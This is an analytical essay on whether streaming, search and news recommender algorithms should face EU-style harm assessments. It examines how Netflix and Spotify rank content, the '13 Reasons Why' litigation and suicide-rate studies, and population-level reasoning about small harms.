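# Harm assessment for the recommendation algorithms of streaming, search and news services

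## How streaming, search and news services choose what people see

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a user, whether or not the user typed a query. Netflix uses one to fill its home page with films and series, Spotify to build playlists and suggest podcasts, Google to rank web pages, and many news sites and apps to arrange their articles. A service's catalogue is the full set of items it could show. The order matters because the catalogue usually holds far more than anyone could look through, and most people pick from what comes first.

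In the European Union, the Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 regulation, requires the largest online platforms and search engines to assess the risks their services pose to society. The largest social media platforms already do this for their feeds. It is harder to say whether all streaming, search and news services should have to assess their algorithms in a similar way, as distinct from the films, songs, pages and articles those algorithms rank. The answer depends first on what the algorithms do, and the companies have published a fair amount about that.

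### From catalogue to screen

Most large recommenders work in stages, because careful scoring takes computing time and the catalogue may be very large. Teaching slides from the ACM Europe Digital Humanism Summer School (2026) describe a big platform, in round numbers, as narrowing a collection of about a billion items to a thousand candidates, ranking a hundred of them and showing ten.

Several programs gather the candidates quickly and roughly, each picking items that might suit the user, such as songs similar to recent plays or whatever is popular this week. *Deploying Semantic ID-based Generative Retrieval for Large-Scale Podcast Discovery at Spotify* (D'Amico, De Nadai and colleagues, 2026) describes one such program, a language model called GLIDE. It uses a listener's recent episodes and a compact profile to generate codes for 30 episodes the listener might want next. A separate ranker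 then orders these along with candidates from other sources. An episode that isn't among the candidates can't be shown, however well it would have scored. In a 21-day randomised test, Spotify added GLIDE's candidates to the pool and kept its standard ranker. Streams of shows that people did not habitually play (under ten minutes in the past 28 days) rose by 5.4%, and streams of shows new to them rose by 14.3%.

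Services with smaller catalogues can skip this stage. *GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental Netflix ranker that scores every title in the catalogue in one pass.

Next, a model predicts whether the user would play each candidate, finish it, abandon it or give it a thumbs-up. Netflix lists the inputs in its help pages as viewing history and ratings, the behaviour of members with similar tastes, facts about the titles, time of day, language and device. It leaves out age and gender. Spotify, in an explanation for listeners updated in March 2026, says it does use age, as well as general location, language, device and the accounts a person follows. It says the most important input is the person's "taste profile", which is built from what they listen to, search for, skip and save.

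To turn predictions into a ranking, the company has to decide how much each response is worth. That decision sets the ranking objective, which is the quantity that engineers build the recommender to maximise, such as expected minutes watched. The same predictions can produce different rankings under different objectives. Suppose the service predicts that a viewer has a 0.30 chance of playing title A and would watch it for 20 minutes, and a 0.20 chance of playing title B and would watch it for 50. A recommender that maximises plays ranks A first. One that maximises expected minutes ranks B first, because B's expected viewing time is 0.20 × 50 = 10 minutes and A's is 0.30 × 20 = 6.

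Real objectives usually combine several responses, and the ranking then depends on how they are weighted. Suppose the service adds a bonus of *c* minutes to the time watched for every play, because it considers finding something to watch valuable in itself. A now scores 0.30 × (20 + *c*) and B scores 0.20 × (50 + *c*). They tie at *c* = 40, B leads if the bonus is smaller, and A leads if it is larger. Someone at the company has to choose the bonus, because the right value can't be determined from the viewing data.

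Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015) wrote in *The Netflix Recommender System* that judging Netflix titles by hours watched gives "far too much credit" to series with many seasons, since a viewer who discovers one can spend several weeks of evenings watching it. Counting the distinct titles viewers discover perhaps overcorrects in favour of films.

Rules then alter the scored list. Some are practical, such as dropping an episode that can't be played in the listener's country, and others enforce the service's policies. According to EconoTimes' *Spotify Excludes More Than 50 Million Tracks From Recommendations* (2026), Spotify said in October 2026 that it had kept more than 50 million tracks it classes as spam or "slop" out of its recommendations during the year. Many of them may still be on the service. Spotify separately reported removing more than 75 million tracks for serious or repeated violations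 of its rules. Removing a track is a publication decision, which determines whether an item is available at all, while leaving it up but never recommending it is a ranking decision.

Payments and costs can also affect recommendations. In Spotify's Discovery Mode, an artist or label marks a song as a priority, which makes Spotify more likely to recommend it. Spotify then takes a commission on the song's streams in the parts of the app where Discovery Mode runs. Spotify says the cost of content, and whether it can earn money from that content, may also influence recommendations in some cases.

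After ranking items, a service has to arrange them on a page. Netflix's home page in 2015 had about 40 rows of up to 75 videos each, and an algorithm picked those rows from the tens of thousands that could have gone on a typical member's page. Other algorithms chose the picture for each title and whether to mention its Oscar or its similarity to something the member had just watched. Position mattered a lot because, by Gomez-Uribe and Hunt's account, a typical member lost interest after 60 to 90 seconds, having looked at 10 to 20 titles. Autoplay extends the ordering beyond the page by starting the next item without any action by the user.

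The service then records whether and how the user responds, and that record becomes training data, which creates a feedback loop. A title near the top gets plays partly because of its position, so it looks popular and stays there. Engineers work against this loop. D'Amico and colleagues drew their training examples from several parts of the Spotify app, gave extra weight to plays that came from randomised placements, and capped the number of examples that any one episode could contribute. Kellogg Insight's *What Lures Netflix Viewers?* describes how Netflix routinely randomises elements of its home page to learn what members prefer.

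*We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* (Said, Pera and Ekstrand, 2025) argues that the field has a more basic problem than popularity, which is that it treats past behaviour as if it were settled preference. Researchers then grade a model on whether it can find the items that people already found, which cannot show whether some other item would have served them better. Spotify's engineers met a small case of this with GLIDE. The version that best recovered past listening did so by recommending popular episodes that matched people's interests less well, and human reviewers and an AI judge both preferred another version.

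Live experiments avoid part of this problem because they record how people respond to the new ranking, but they include only the responses that the company chose to log.

### How the services differ

Video, music, search, news and social media services all use some version of these stages. The table shows typical cases, but its categories differ from those in the legal definitions.

| Service | Who supplies the items | Who pays | Does the user ask for something? | What the ranking usually aims at |
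|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video on demand | The service, which licenses or commissions each title | Subscribers, and advertisers on cheaper plans | Sometimes | Viewing time and continued subscription |
| Music and podcasts | Labels, distributors, independent artists and podcasters | Subscribers and advertisers, plus rights holders through commissions | Sometimes | Listening, discovery and continued use |
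| Web search | Anyone with a public web page | Mostly advertisers | Almost always | Relevance to the query, estimated from clicks and human raters |
| News | A publisher's own journalists or, on an aggregator, many publishers | Readers, advertisers or the public purse | Rarely | Clicks, reading time and subscriptions, alongside editors' judgement |
| Social media | The users | Mostly advertisers | Rarely | Predicted reactions, time spent and return visits |

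Video-on-demand services differ most from social media in how they get their content. People at Netflix chose to license or commission every title before any algorithm ranked it. Music services look similar to listeners, but the tens of millions of spam tracks on Spotify show how easily material gets onto the service. In this respect, music services have much in common with social platforms.

Search overlaps with recommendation, although a query gives the ranker a statement of what the person wants, which the other services mostly lack. In 2015, a Netflix member who typed "usual", presumably looking for *The Usual Suspects*, was recommended other titles because Netflix did not carry that film. Netflix's search results still depend partly on a prediction of what the member would enjoy, and a Spotify listener who searches for "low key country and rock" may get a playlist made for that search.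 The definition at the start therefore covers software that answers queries as well as software that makes unprompted suggestions.

Streaming companies have stressed that they differ from other services in who pays them. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt argued that a company funded entirely by monthly fees, with an easy way to cancel, earns most by giving members the most value. The argument is reasonable, but there are two objections to it. Netflix has sold a plan with advertising since 2022, so fees are no longer its only income. And even in 2015, when it had no advertisers, the company could not observe value directly. It found that viewing time correlated strongly with staying subscribed, so it built its algorithms to increase both. It was therefore optimising for engagement, the measured use of a service in clicks, plays, minutes and return visits, even without advertisers.

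"Engagement" is still only one of the things a recommender can pursue. Franck and Peitz (2026), in *Recommendation Power*, a legal and economic analysis of the EU's Digital Markets Act (the rules for the largest "gatekeeper" platforms), sort the possible objectives into sixteen categories. The benchmark is independent advice, roughly what an adviser with no stake in the outcome would recommend. The other fifteen may pull a ranking away from it:

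- **Value now:** earning from third parties' transactions, selling the platform's own offers, extracting more from users, sponsored recommendations, creating space for advertising, and learning users' preferences.
- **Value later:** engagement and retention, shaping how users perceive the options, steering demand for operational reasons, deepening dependence on the company's other products, and preserving the platform's place as the gateway.
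- **Influence, welfare and integrity:** persuasion on behalf of third parties, ideological and social influence, welfare and the public interest, and the platform's own integrity and safety.

One service can pursue several of these at once. Spotify's spam filter belongs with integrity and safety, while its Discovery Mode looks like sponsored recommendation. Netflix randomises home pages to learn preferences, which it uses to improve retention. Franck and Peitz point out that users and businesses often cannot observe whether a prominent place reflects relevance, payment or a platform's preference for its own products. In the invented example, title B might come first because people watch it longer or because the service owns it and pays no licence fee, and viewers could not tell which from the screen.

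### Netflix in 2015 and the models since

"The Netflix Recommender System" (2015) remains an unusually full account of a streaming recommender by people who ran one. Netflix then had more than 65 million members, who streamed over 100 million hours a day. Recommendations influenced what members chose for about 80% of those hours, and search accounted for the rest. When Netflix mainly sent DVDs by post, it relied on predicting how many stars a member would give a film. By 2015 it used several algorithms. One ranked the whole catalogue for each member, combining personal signals with general popularity. Others selected a few top titles, identified short-lived trends, predicted which half-watched series a member meant to resume, and listed titles similar to a given one.

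Gomez-Uribe and Hunt also reported that personalisation spread viewing across more videos. Their measure, the effective catalogue size, is close to 1 if one video accounts for nearly all viewing, and equals the number of videos if all are viewed equally. In one comparison, it was roughly four times as high under personalised ranking as under ranking by popularity. They acknowledged that random suggestions might spread viewing further, so they put more weight on the finding that members played a larger share of what the personalised system offered.

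Netflix chose between algorithms by randomly assigning members to different versions and comparing viewing hours and cancellations, typically over two to six months. Retention was hard to change. If half the members in a test stay, detecting a difference of 0.1 percentage points takes about two million members in each group. Viewing time responds sooner, which helps explain why the objective includes it. By its own estimate, Netflix saved more than $1 billion a year through personalisation and recommendations together, mostly by keeping subscribers it would otherwise have to replace.

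Since 2025 both Netflix and Spotify have been moving from many specialised models towards a few large shared ones. *One model to rule recommendations* (Feng, 2025), a talk by a Netflix engineer, describes a design in which one central model learns from members' histories and many ranking systems reuse the result. According to *AI Product Management at Spotify* (Lindström, Vohra and Corona, 2026), Spotify now has a product manager for a recommendation "foundation model", a large model that many different uses share.

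GenRec is the most detailed public example from a video service. Netflix's existing ranker depends on thousands of signals that engineers designed by hand. GenRec replaces them with a written account of the member's history, produced by software that keeps long plays and thumbs-up in full, summarises binge-watching sessions and drops very short plays. A language model converts this text into a list of numbers, which a final layer uses to score every title. On past data, GenRec beat the existing ranker by about 1.6% on a measure of how near the top it placed the titles people went on to play, using about one-fortieth of the labelled examples in the final training stage. In a four-week live test on roughly 10% of Netflix's traffic, the company's core metric rose by 0.006%.

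That gain is tiny, though statistically significant at Netflix's scale, and it is weak evidence of how much recommendation matters overall. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, an economic study of Netflix viewing, estimated that engagement would fall by 12% if a simple popularity ranking replaced the current system.

The objective of these systems has changed less than the technology. Li and colleagues describe the goal as long-term value to the member, which they treat as a proxy for satisfaction and retention. They warn that a model trained on raw viewing might favour binge-watching over discovery, or immediate clicks over long-term retention. They therefore give a play more weight in training if similar plays have tended to bring members back, lead them to a wider part of the catalogue or keep them using the service. They use further weights to balance films against games, live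 events and podcasts, and new titles against old ones, to suit the business. This objective is longer-term than maximising minutes watched, but it still infers satisfaction from records of use, which would not reveal a harm that left people watching as much as before.

Spotify has put more of its effort into letting listeners direct its recommendations. *Textual User Taste* (Damianou, 2026) describes taste profiles that a model writes from listening behaviour and that Spotify has deployed to millions of users. Adding them to the older numerical profiles improved the ranking of search results by 2.2% on a standard measure, and the prediction of future tracks by 0.6%. The profiles respond to requests for more of something, but do worse with requests for less of something and with short-term changes of taste. According to Hypebot's *Spotify Now Lets Listeners Tell Its Algorithm What They Want*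 (2026), some paying subscribers can now describe in their own words what they want to hear. Netflix's product and technology chief, Elizabeth Stone, similarly promised a more interactive way of choosing what to watch in Bloomberg's *Netflix Aims to Use AI to Help Viewers Manage Content Overload* (2026).

### The case for mandatory assessment

A harm assessment is a documented study of the harm a system may cause and the measures taken to reduce it. The case for requiring streaming, search and news services to produce one consists of five claims.

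1. Ranking has effects that researchers can separate from the effects of the content.
2. Those effects can add up to population-level harm: a worsening of outcomes across a large group that shows in rates or averages, even where nobody can trace a single case to its cause.
3. There is evidence of such harm in streaming, search and news services.
4. A harm assessment would find the harm and reduce it, at a cost worth paying.
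5. Services and regulators can do all this without restricting what anyone publishes.

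## Telling the effect of a recommender from the effect of its content

The first of the five claims is that researchers can separate the effects of ranking from the effects of the content. Cobbe and Singh make a similar argument in *Regulating Recommending*. They write that a video promoting a conspiracy theory becomes a public policy issue only when it reaches a large audience alongside similar videos that reinforce its message, and that recommenders help to bring this about. Their argument is mainly about user uploads, and they consider services that choose their own catalogues, such as Netflix, much less likely to spread hate speech or extremism. But a licensed drama can also affect some viewers far worse than others, so it matters who sees it on those services too.

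### One catalogue, two rankings

A recommender's effect is the difference in an outcome when the catalogue stays the same and only the ranking changes. Let *C* be the catalogue, *R* the ranking in use and *B* the baseline ranking, which is the alternative ordering used for comparison. *Y* is the outcome, such as hours of sleep or hospital admissions across a population. Then:

Effect of the recommender = E[*Y*(*C*, *R*)] − E[*Y*(*C*, *B*)]

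E stands for the expected value. The same people can't see both rankings at once, so researchers have to estimate one of the two terms, ideally by giving different rankings to randomly chosen groups. The effect of a single item is defined similarly, but with the ranking method kept the same and the item removed from the catalogue.

Suppose a distressing drama series causes one case of serious harm per 10,000 viewings, and that these cases would not otherwise occur. Under the baseline ranking it gets 10,000 viewings, and under the recommender 30,000. If people who miss the series watch something harmless instead, the expected numbers of cases are:

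| | Baseline ranking | Recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Series in the catalogue | 1 | 3 |
| Series removed | 0 | 0 |

Going back to the baseline would prevent two of the three cases, so the recommender adds two, while the series accounts for all three because removing it would prevent them all. These figures add up to five because two cases require both the series and the recommender and are counted twice. It makes sense to ask how much harm either change would prevent, but there is no single correct way to divide the three cases between content and ranking.

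The effect also depends on who watches. If the recommender's 30,000 viewings all go to people at ten times the ordinary risk, 30 cases are expected, 29 more than without the recommender. Tripling the audience without changing its risk would have added two cases. Showing the series to the high-risk group without enlarging the audience would have added nine. The other 18 occur only because the recommender does both.

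This can happen without anyone intending it. If people who are already distressed are more likely to finish such a series, a model that predicts completion will rank it higher for them, even with no data about their health. A recommender could also reduce the number of cases. If the 30,000 viewings went to people at a tenth of the ordinary risk, the expected number would be 0.3, which is lower than under the baseline despite three times the viewing. A count of viewings is therefore a poor measure of harm without information about the viewers.

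That information can mislead too. People at high risk suffer more harm than average whether or not they watch the series, so simply comparing viewers with non-viewers would overstate the harm the series caused.

The formula holds the catalogue fixed, so it may understate what a recommender does in the long run. Over several years, the ranking helps to determine what goes into the catalogue. A studio that sees which series the recommender favours may make more like them.

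### Choosing the baseline

The example has no answer without a baseline, and several baselines are reasonable. The table below gives invented figures for four of them. The recommender stays at 30,000 viewings and three cases throughout, and everyone is at ordinary risk.

| Baseline ranking | What it favours | Viewings of the series | Expected cases | Cases the recommender adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
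| Newest first | Recent releases | 10,000 | 1 | 2 |
| Most popular | Titles that already have an audience | 50,000 | 5 | −2 |
| Random | All titles equally | 1,000 | 0.1 | 2.9 |
| Chosen by editors | Titles the editors think worth watching | 20,000 | 2 | 1 |

People often say a recommender "amplifies" an item, meaning that it gives the item more exposure than it would otherwise have had. Here the recommender triples the series' audience compared with a newest-first ranking, but cuts it by two-fifths compared with a popularity ranking. Both comparisons are correct, so a critic or a company could cite whichever supports their case.

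None of these baselines is neutral. Ranking by date rewards whoever publishes most often, and for films the date of arrival has little to do with what people want to watch. A popularity ranking includes the recommender's own past effects because of the feedback loop. The results of random order depend on what is in the catalogue. On a music service with tens of millions of spam tracks, random order would give spam so much exposure that almost any real song would look amplified. A selection made by editors reflects their tastes and aims.

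Netflix found in 2015 that personalisation spread viewing across more titles than a popularity ranking did. A comparison with random order might not have shown the same effect.

Cobbe and Singh build one of these baselines into their definition of recommending, which excludes a newest-first feed of the accounts a person follows. This baseline works fairly well for social media, where users have at least chosen the accounts. It's harder to apply to Netflix, where members mostly see a catalogue that somebody else assembled.

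The choice of baseline should usually depend on the decision that the comparison is meant to inform. A regulator considering whether to require an unpersonalised home page should use one as the baseline. An engineer who suspects that one signal does harm should compare the ranker with and without that signal. In their own live tests, companies normally compare a new ranker with the current one. This shows whether the change makes things worse, but it can't detect harm that both versions do equally. A finding that holds against several plausible baselines deserves more confidence than one that depends on a particular baseline.

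### The suit over "13 Reasons Why"

A lawsuit against Netflix raised the distinction between recommending content and the content itself. Netflix released "13 Reasons Why", a drama about a teenager's suicide, on 31 March 2017. According to her family, a 16-year-old girl in California watched it in April and died by suicide on 28 April. Her estate, father and two brothers sued in 2021, on behalf of themselves and other families.

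Their lawyers, Gregory Keenan, Andrew Grimm and colleagues, alleged in the *Complaint for Failure to Adequately Warn, Wrongful Death, and Negligence* (2021) that Netflix had failed to warn viewers that the series could cause suicide, and had used its data about individual members to target vulnerable children and manipulate them into watching. They wrote that they were not suing Netflix for making, showing or advertising the series.

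The targeting allegation resembles the invented case in which the recommender finds both more viewers and more vulnerable ones. The lawyers had little evidence for either part. They cited a 2013 statement that recommendations drove 75% of viewing on Netflix, and inferred that recommendations had probably influenced the girl's choices too. But that figure is an average over all members and titles, and it does not show what people would have watched under another ranking. A teenager who heard about a hit series at school might well have looked for it anyway. The lawyers added that there was no reason to think Netflix had treated her differently from its other users. That makes it more likely that Netflix recommended the series to her, but it does not support the allegation that the system picked out vulnerable children.

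In its *Defendant's Notice of Motions and Special Motion to Strike* (2021), Netflix replied that the recommendation theory "cannot be disentangled" from the allegation that the series was dangerous. A duty to keep the series away from vulnerable viewers would make no sense if it did not harm them. Netflix also argued that its recommendations were protected speech, and denied that its algorithm used demographic information to target young, vulnerable people. Even if that denial is true, vulnerable people may have seen the series more often, since a recommender could reach them through their viewing history.

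In January 2022, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the Northern District of California sided with Netflix in *The Estate of B.H. v. Netflix, Inc* (2022). Ruling on an amended complaint, she rejected the family's attempt to separate the recommendations from the show. She wrote, "Without the content, there would be no claim." She pointed out that the family's own account of the targeting described manipulating children into watching content deeply harmful to them. She relied partly on an earlier California case about a film that allegedly drew violent people to the area around a cinema. The plaintiff in that case had also argued that the claim concerned a failure to warn and not the film, and the court had rejected that argument.

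The judge gave four grounds for dismissal:

- The brothers could not sue for wrongful death, because the girl had a surviving parent.
- The other claims came four years after her death, and the limit was two.
- Strict liability, which is liability without proof of fault, does not apply to books, films and other media.
- Netflix owed the family no duty of care. The alleged targeting did not give it the kind of control over viewers that a university, for example, has over its students.

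She did not decide whether the First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred the claims altogether.

The judge's remark about content is correct about causes, but it doesn't show that recommending has no effect of its own. In the invented example, too, no cases would occur without the series, but two of the three would disappear if the ranking changed. She was deciding whether the claims arose from protected expression and whether California law provided a remedy. A claim can depend on content for those purposes even if a researcher could measure the effect of ranking separately.

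Netflix's argument is stronger against some remedies than against measurement. A rule against recommending a particular series to vulnerable people does require someone to decide that the series endangers them. But researchers could give two groups of people different rankings of the whole catalogue, record sleep or distress in both, and find a difference without having judged any title beforehand.

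The appeals did not resolve the question. In February 2024 the Ninth Circuit appeal court upheld the dismissal in *The Estate of Isabella "Bella" Herndon v. Netflix, Inc* (2024), but only because the time limit had passed and the brothers lacked standing. Its decision did not discuss recommendations and was not a precedent. A year later the U.S. Supreme Court, in the same case (docketed in 2024), vacated that judgment and sent the case back for the appeal court to reconsider in light of another ruling. The family's petition had raised questions of jurisdiction, according to Mealey's *Netflix Wrongful Death Class Petition Granted* (2025). The family had sued in a California state court and objected when Netflix moved the case to a federal one.

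### What the suicide-rate studies measured

The lawyers also relied on research into suicide rates after the series came out. In the best-known study, published in 2019, Jeffrey Bridge and colleagues compared US rates after the release with the pattern of earlier months. *Romer study fails at following core principles of reanalysis* (Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues, 2020) restates the finding as a significant association between the release and a rise in suicide among 10- to 17-year-olds. The family's complaint put the increase in April 2017 at 28.9%.

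Daniel Romer of the University of Pennsylvania doubted the result because the 2019 study had found its effect in boys, although the main character is a girl, and because he thought it had not allowed for a strong upward trend in suicide, especially among boys between 2016 and 2017. In *Reanalysis of the Bridge et al. study of suicide* (2020), Romer analysed the same data with a model that removed national trends and the tendency of each month's rate to resemble the last. The rise among boys in April was then no greater than the rise in March, before the release, and he found no effect later in the year. Girls showed a small, statistically non-significant rise in April alone, which Romer thought might reflect a mixture of harmful and protective effects.

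Bridge and colleagues replied that boys account for most suicide deaths in this age group and might identify with the character's distress. They also suggested that promotion before the release could have had an effect, which would explain the March figure. Romer answered in *Reanalysis of the effects of "13 Reasons Why"* (2020) that it was implausible for advertising a show to do as much harm as the show itself. The March figure is a serious problem for the original finding. If promotion explains it, some of the harm came from publicity that reached people before they had seen any of the show.

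Other research leaves the effect of "13 Reasons Why" uncertain. *Systematic review and meta-analyses of suicidal outcomes following fictional portrayals of suicide* rated two further studies of the series, one American and one Canadian, as having a moderate risk of bias. Both adjusted for long-term trends and seasons. The four studies of suicide deaths after other programmes had more serious flaws. *Towards the Influence of Media on Suicidality*, which reviewed 27 studies of the series published up to January 2023, found reports of increased suicide and self-harm, but also of less stigma and more willingness to seek help. It concluded that the studies' methods were too weak to show whether the series caused these effects.

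Even a perfect version of these studies would not isolate the recommender's effect. They compare the time before the series was available with the time after, so they estimate the combined effect of adding it to the catalogue and promoting it in every way. That is the difference between the two rows in the small table above, whereas the recommender's effect is the difference between the columns. If the true increase was 28.9%, nearly all of it might have occurred if the series had only appeared in an unpersonalised list of new releases, or much of it might have depended on personal recommendations. National rates do not show which of the young people who died had watched the series, or how they found it.

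People could come across *13 Reasons Why* in many ways. *Suicide portrayal in the Canadian media* reports that it was the third most popular show on Netflix across 32 countries in 2017 and started a national conversation about suicide. Internet searches related to suicide rose by 19% in the three weeks after its release. This publicity also complicates the definition of a recommender's effect. If recommendations help to make a series a hit, even people whose own home page never showed it will hear about it from friends and newspapers. An experiment that randomises individual viewers would miss that part of the effect, because the publicity would reach both groups.

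Netflix could still use its own records to find out how many more viewings a series got because of its ranking, and whether those viewings came disproportionately from people whose history suggested distress. Health researchers would have to supply the risk per viewing for such people. Multiplying the number of extra viewings by that risk would give an estimate of the harm that ranking adds, without waiting for a rare outcome to appear in an experiment. The estimate would be only as reliable as the risk figure, and researchers disagree on whether the average effect of "13 Reasons Why" was harmful.

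### Autoplay, artwork and search

Autoplay starts the next episode without any action from the viewer. It changes neither the catalogue nor the order, because the second episode follows the first either way. The formula still works if *R* covers how the service presents items as well as how it orders them. The natural baseline is the same series with a pause after each episode, which a company can test by switching autoplay off for some viewers.

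*Netflix Sued in Ohio Over Kids' Data and Autoplay* (Levine, 2026) describes a proposed class action by Ohio parents who allege that Netflix uses autoplay and other features to keep children watching. No court had certified the class when Levine wrote, and the allegations are untested. The parents' theory depends less on content than the one in the earlier suit, because a child can lose sleep watching even a harmless cartoon. Content can still matter, however. The family's complaint about "13 Reasons Why" said that the first season grew much more graphic, with no second warning until the ninth episode. Autoplay could therefore take a viewer who had chosen a fairly tame first episode to scenes she would not have chosen.

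Personalised artwork is harder to classify, because the pictures are content that somebody made but an algorithm decides who sees each one. Two Netflix members may see the same series in the same position under different pictures. A picture of a couple might attract a viewer who likes romances to the distressing series in the example, when a darker image would have put her off. The simplest approach is to treat all the available pictures as part of the catalogue and the choice among them as part of the ranking, with one picture for everyone as the baseline. This doesn't work if software generates a new image for each viewer, because the catalogue is then no longer fixed.

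The baseline problem is most extreme in search. A web page with dangerous medical advice might have no links from other sites, so that people reach it only through a search engine. Compared with random order, the engine is responsible for practically every visit, because nobody would find that page by chance among billions. It may be responsible for very few if the baseline is instead a simple engine that matches the words of the query. Cobbe and Singh draw a similar line, counting search as recommending only when predictions about the user or similar factors influence the order, and not when the order depends solely on the query. A word-matching baseline is more useful than random order, because a search engine that returned pages at random would be useless. Even with that baseline, the person's query is a third cause alongside the page and the ranking, and a visit may require all three.

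## What counts as harm to a population

The second claim in the case for assessment is that the effects of ranking can add up to population-level harm, meaning rates or averages of outcomes that are worse than they would be under a baseline ranking. Outcomes here are things that matter to people apart from the service, such as sleep, health, knowledge and income. Hours watched don't count by themselves, since an extra hour may be good or bad for the viewer.

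Courts usually deal with injury to individuals rather than harm to a population. The family in the "13 Reasons Why" suit had to connect one death to one company's conduct. A study of rates can skip that step, and it may find a powerful cause that explains little of the variation between individuals. The epidemiologist Michael Marmot gives an example from British civil servants in *Economic and social determinants of disease* (2001). Age, smoking and job level together explained only 7% of the individual variation in lung cancer deaths, because most smokers die of something else, but 95% of those deaths were among smokers. Conversely, a severe injury to one person can leave the population's rates unchanged.

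A recommendation algorithm can influence people without harming them. Every ranking influences people, because whatever comes first is chosen more often. An algorithm that moved ten million viewers from comedies to cooking programmes would have a large effect but might harm nobody.

Dissatisfaction isn't a reliable sign of harm either. A viewer may find her recommendations useless and be unharmed, or love them and lose sleep watching them. Regret is useful evidence, but it doesn't measure harm. *Social media is harming adolescents at a scale large enough to cause changes* (Haidt and Rausch, 2026) reports a survey in which 17% of Americans aged 18 to 27 wished Netflix had never existed, against 47% for TikTok. The figure for YouTube was only 15%, although Haidt and Rausch count it among the harmful platforms.

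A change in taste is the hardest case. Someone who gets into jazz at forty because Spotify kept suggesting it would probably say she had found out what she liked. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models this process with a consumer who learns her own preferences only from what she has tried, and a provider that controls how fast she learns by choosing what to offer. A new taste can therefore be a discovery, and calling it a harm requires some standard by which the person is worse off.

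### Small shifts across many people

The idea that tiny effects can matter comes from public health. In *Sick individuals and sick populations*, Rose (1985) distinguished why a particular person falls ill from why a population has the rate of illness it has. Blood pressure varied about as much among Kenyan nomads as among London civil servants, perhaps for the same mainly genetic reasons. But the whole distribution was higher in London, and comparing Londoners with each other could not explain why.

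Rose also showed that a small risk to many people can produce more cases than a large risk to a few. In the figures he used, Down's syndrome occurred in 0.7 of every 1,000 births to mothers under 30 and 13.1 of every 1,000 to mothers aged 40 to 44. But because mothers under 30 accounted for 78% of all births, they had 51% of the affected babies, compared with 13% for mothers aged 40 and over.

The same thing happens with a trait that varies by degrees. Take 100 million people whose scores for sleeplessness follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and count as a case anyone more than two standard deviations above the average. A standard deviation is a measure of how widely the scores spread. If Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve below the point *z*, then:

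- Before any shift, the share of cases is 1 − Φ(2) = 2.28%.
- If everyone moves up by 0.02 standard deviations, the line is only 1.98 above the new average, and the share is 1 − Φ(1.98) = 2.39%.

The difference is about 110,000 people, more than if a hazard made all 100,000 people in a group into cases. But hardly anyone would notice the shift. If nightly sleep had a standard deviation of one hour, a shift of 0.02 standard deviations would be 72 seconds.

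Harm of this kind is also easy to miss when nearly everyone is exposed to its cause. Rose wrote that if everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, studies comparing individuals would conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease. Recommenders come fairly close to that level of exposure, because nearly every member of a service like Netflix gets a personalised page. Comparing members with one another may show who is susceptible, but not what the page does to all of them. An experiment that withholds personalisation from some people can show this, but it has to be large. By the usual standards (80% power at the 5% level), detecting a shift of 0.02 standard deviations takes about 39,000 people in each group. Netflix runs larger tests than that on retention, but few outside researchers could.

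### What the arithmetic assumes

The figure of 110,000 assumes that the whole curve shifts by the same amount. The table uses the same 100 million people and the same line but varies which people shift.

| Who moves | Change in the average | Extra cases |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, up by 0.02 | 0.02 | 110,000 |
| A random 1% of people, up by 2 | 0.02 | 477,000 |
| Only people below the average, up by 0.04 | 0.02 | 0 |
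| A random half up by 0.2, the other half down by 0.2 | 0 | 217,000 |

The last row is the hardest case for a company that reports only averages, because its average would show no effect. For alcohol, there is evidence that the curve moves as a whole. According to *Public mental health from an international perspective*, Rose found that a population's average drinking closely tracked its share of problem drinkers. A recommender is less likely to move everyone equally, because it is designed to treat people differently.

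The effect also has to last. If each person spent only one month a year in the shifted state, there would be about 9,000 extra cases at any one time. If instead the shift grew by 0.02 a year for five years, there would be about 600,000.

Finally, the count of cases is a good measure only if the threshold marks a real change, such as the point at which drivers start to fall asleep at the wheel. The 110,000 people who cross it have each moved by 0.02, and someone who goes from 1.99 to 2.01 is barely worse off. If researchers chose the threshold for convenience, it is better to report the average shift and ask whether 72 seconds of sleep matters.

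Haidt and Rausch apply this reasoning to social media with a much larger shift. In experiments where people cut back their use, wellbeing rose by an average of about 0.22 standard deviations. On a common wellbeing scale, with an average near 51 and a standard deviation near 7, scores below 41 suggest clinical depression. Moving everyone up by 0.22 standard deviations would cut the share below that line by roughly a third. This calculation relies on all the assumptions above, and the shift comes from trials that mostly lasted weeks. The US National Academies concluded, in a report quoted by Mansfield and colleagues (2025), that the published literature did not support the view that social media changes adolescent health at the population level.

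Short trials might also understate the harm. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, points out that they typically measure what happens when one person quits social media for a few weeks while her friends keep using it. Her friends still show her posts, and may socialise less in person. Felton compares her to a smoker who quits in a badly ventilated building full of smokers. Assigning whole schools to quit would capture more of the effects of friends' use. These effects are probably weaker for streaming, since people can watch a series without their friends, although they do talk about popular ones.

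Researchers often use Rose's argument when they find small effects. *Effects of Screen-Based Leisure Time on 24 Subsequent Health and Wellbeing Outcomes* reports weak effects on sleep, body mass index and other outcomes, and suggests that reducing screen time across a population could still be worthwhile. *Navigating the adolescent digital playground* similarly describes small associations among American adolescents as subtle differences in risk spread over a large population. These interpretations may be right, but multiplying a small effect by a large population also multiplies any error in the estimate. For example, people who sleep badly may watch more at night because they are already awake. If a study fails to account for this and finds a spurious shift of 0.02, that shift will also yield 110,000 cases.

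The second claim is therefore true of what can happen, but it is not evidence that any particular recommender has changed sleep or mood by 0.02, or at all.

### The candidate harms

The DSA has its own legal categories of systemic risk. The list below sorts the possible harms by who bears them and how researchers could measure them.

| Candidate harm | Who bears it | What would measure it |
|---|---|---|
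| Lost time and sleep | Users, and people who depend on them | Sleep records, and whether users later regret the time |
| Worse mental health | Users, especially those already at risk | Symptom questionnaires, hospital admissions |
| Exposure of children | Children and their parents | Share of children's viewing that carries content warnings, and distress afterwards |
| False belief | Those who believe it, and people affected by what they do | Survey questions with checkable answers |
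| Narrower news | Readers, and anyone affected by how they vote | Range of topics and outlets read, knowledge of major events |
| Concentration of culture | Audiences, and creators of less popular work | Effective catalogue size, number of genres with a living audience |
| Unequal chances for creators | Musicians, film-makers, publishers, website owners | Exposure of comparable work by different creators |

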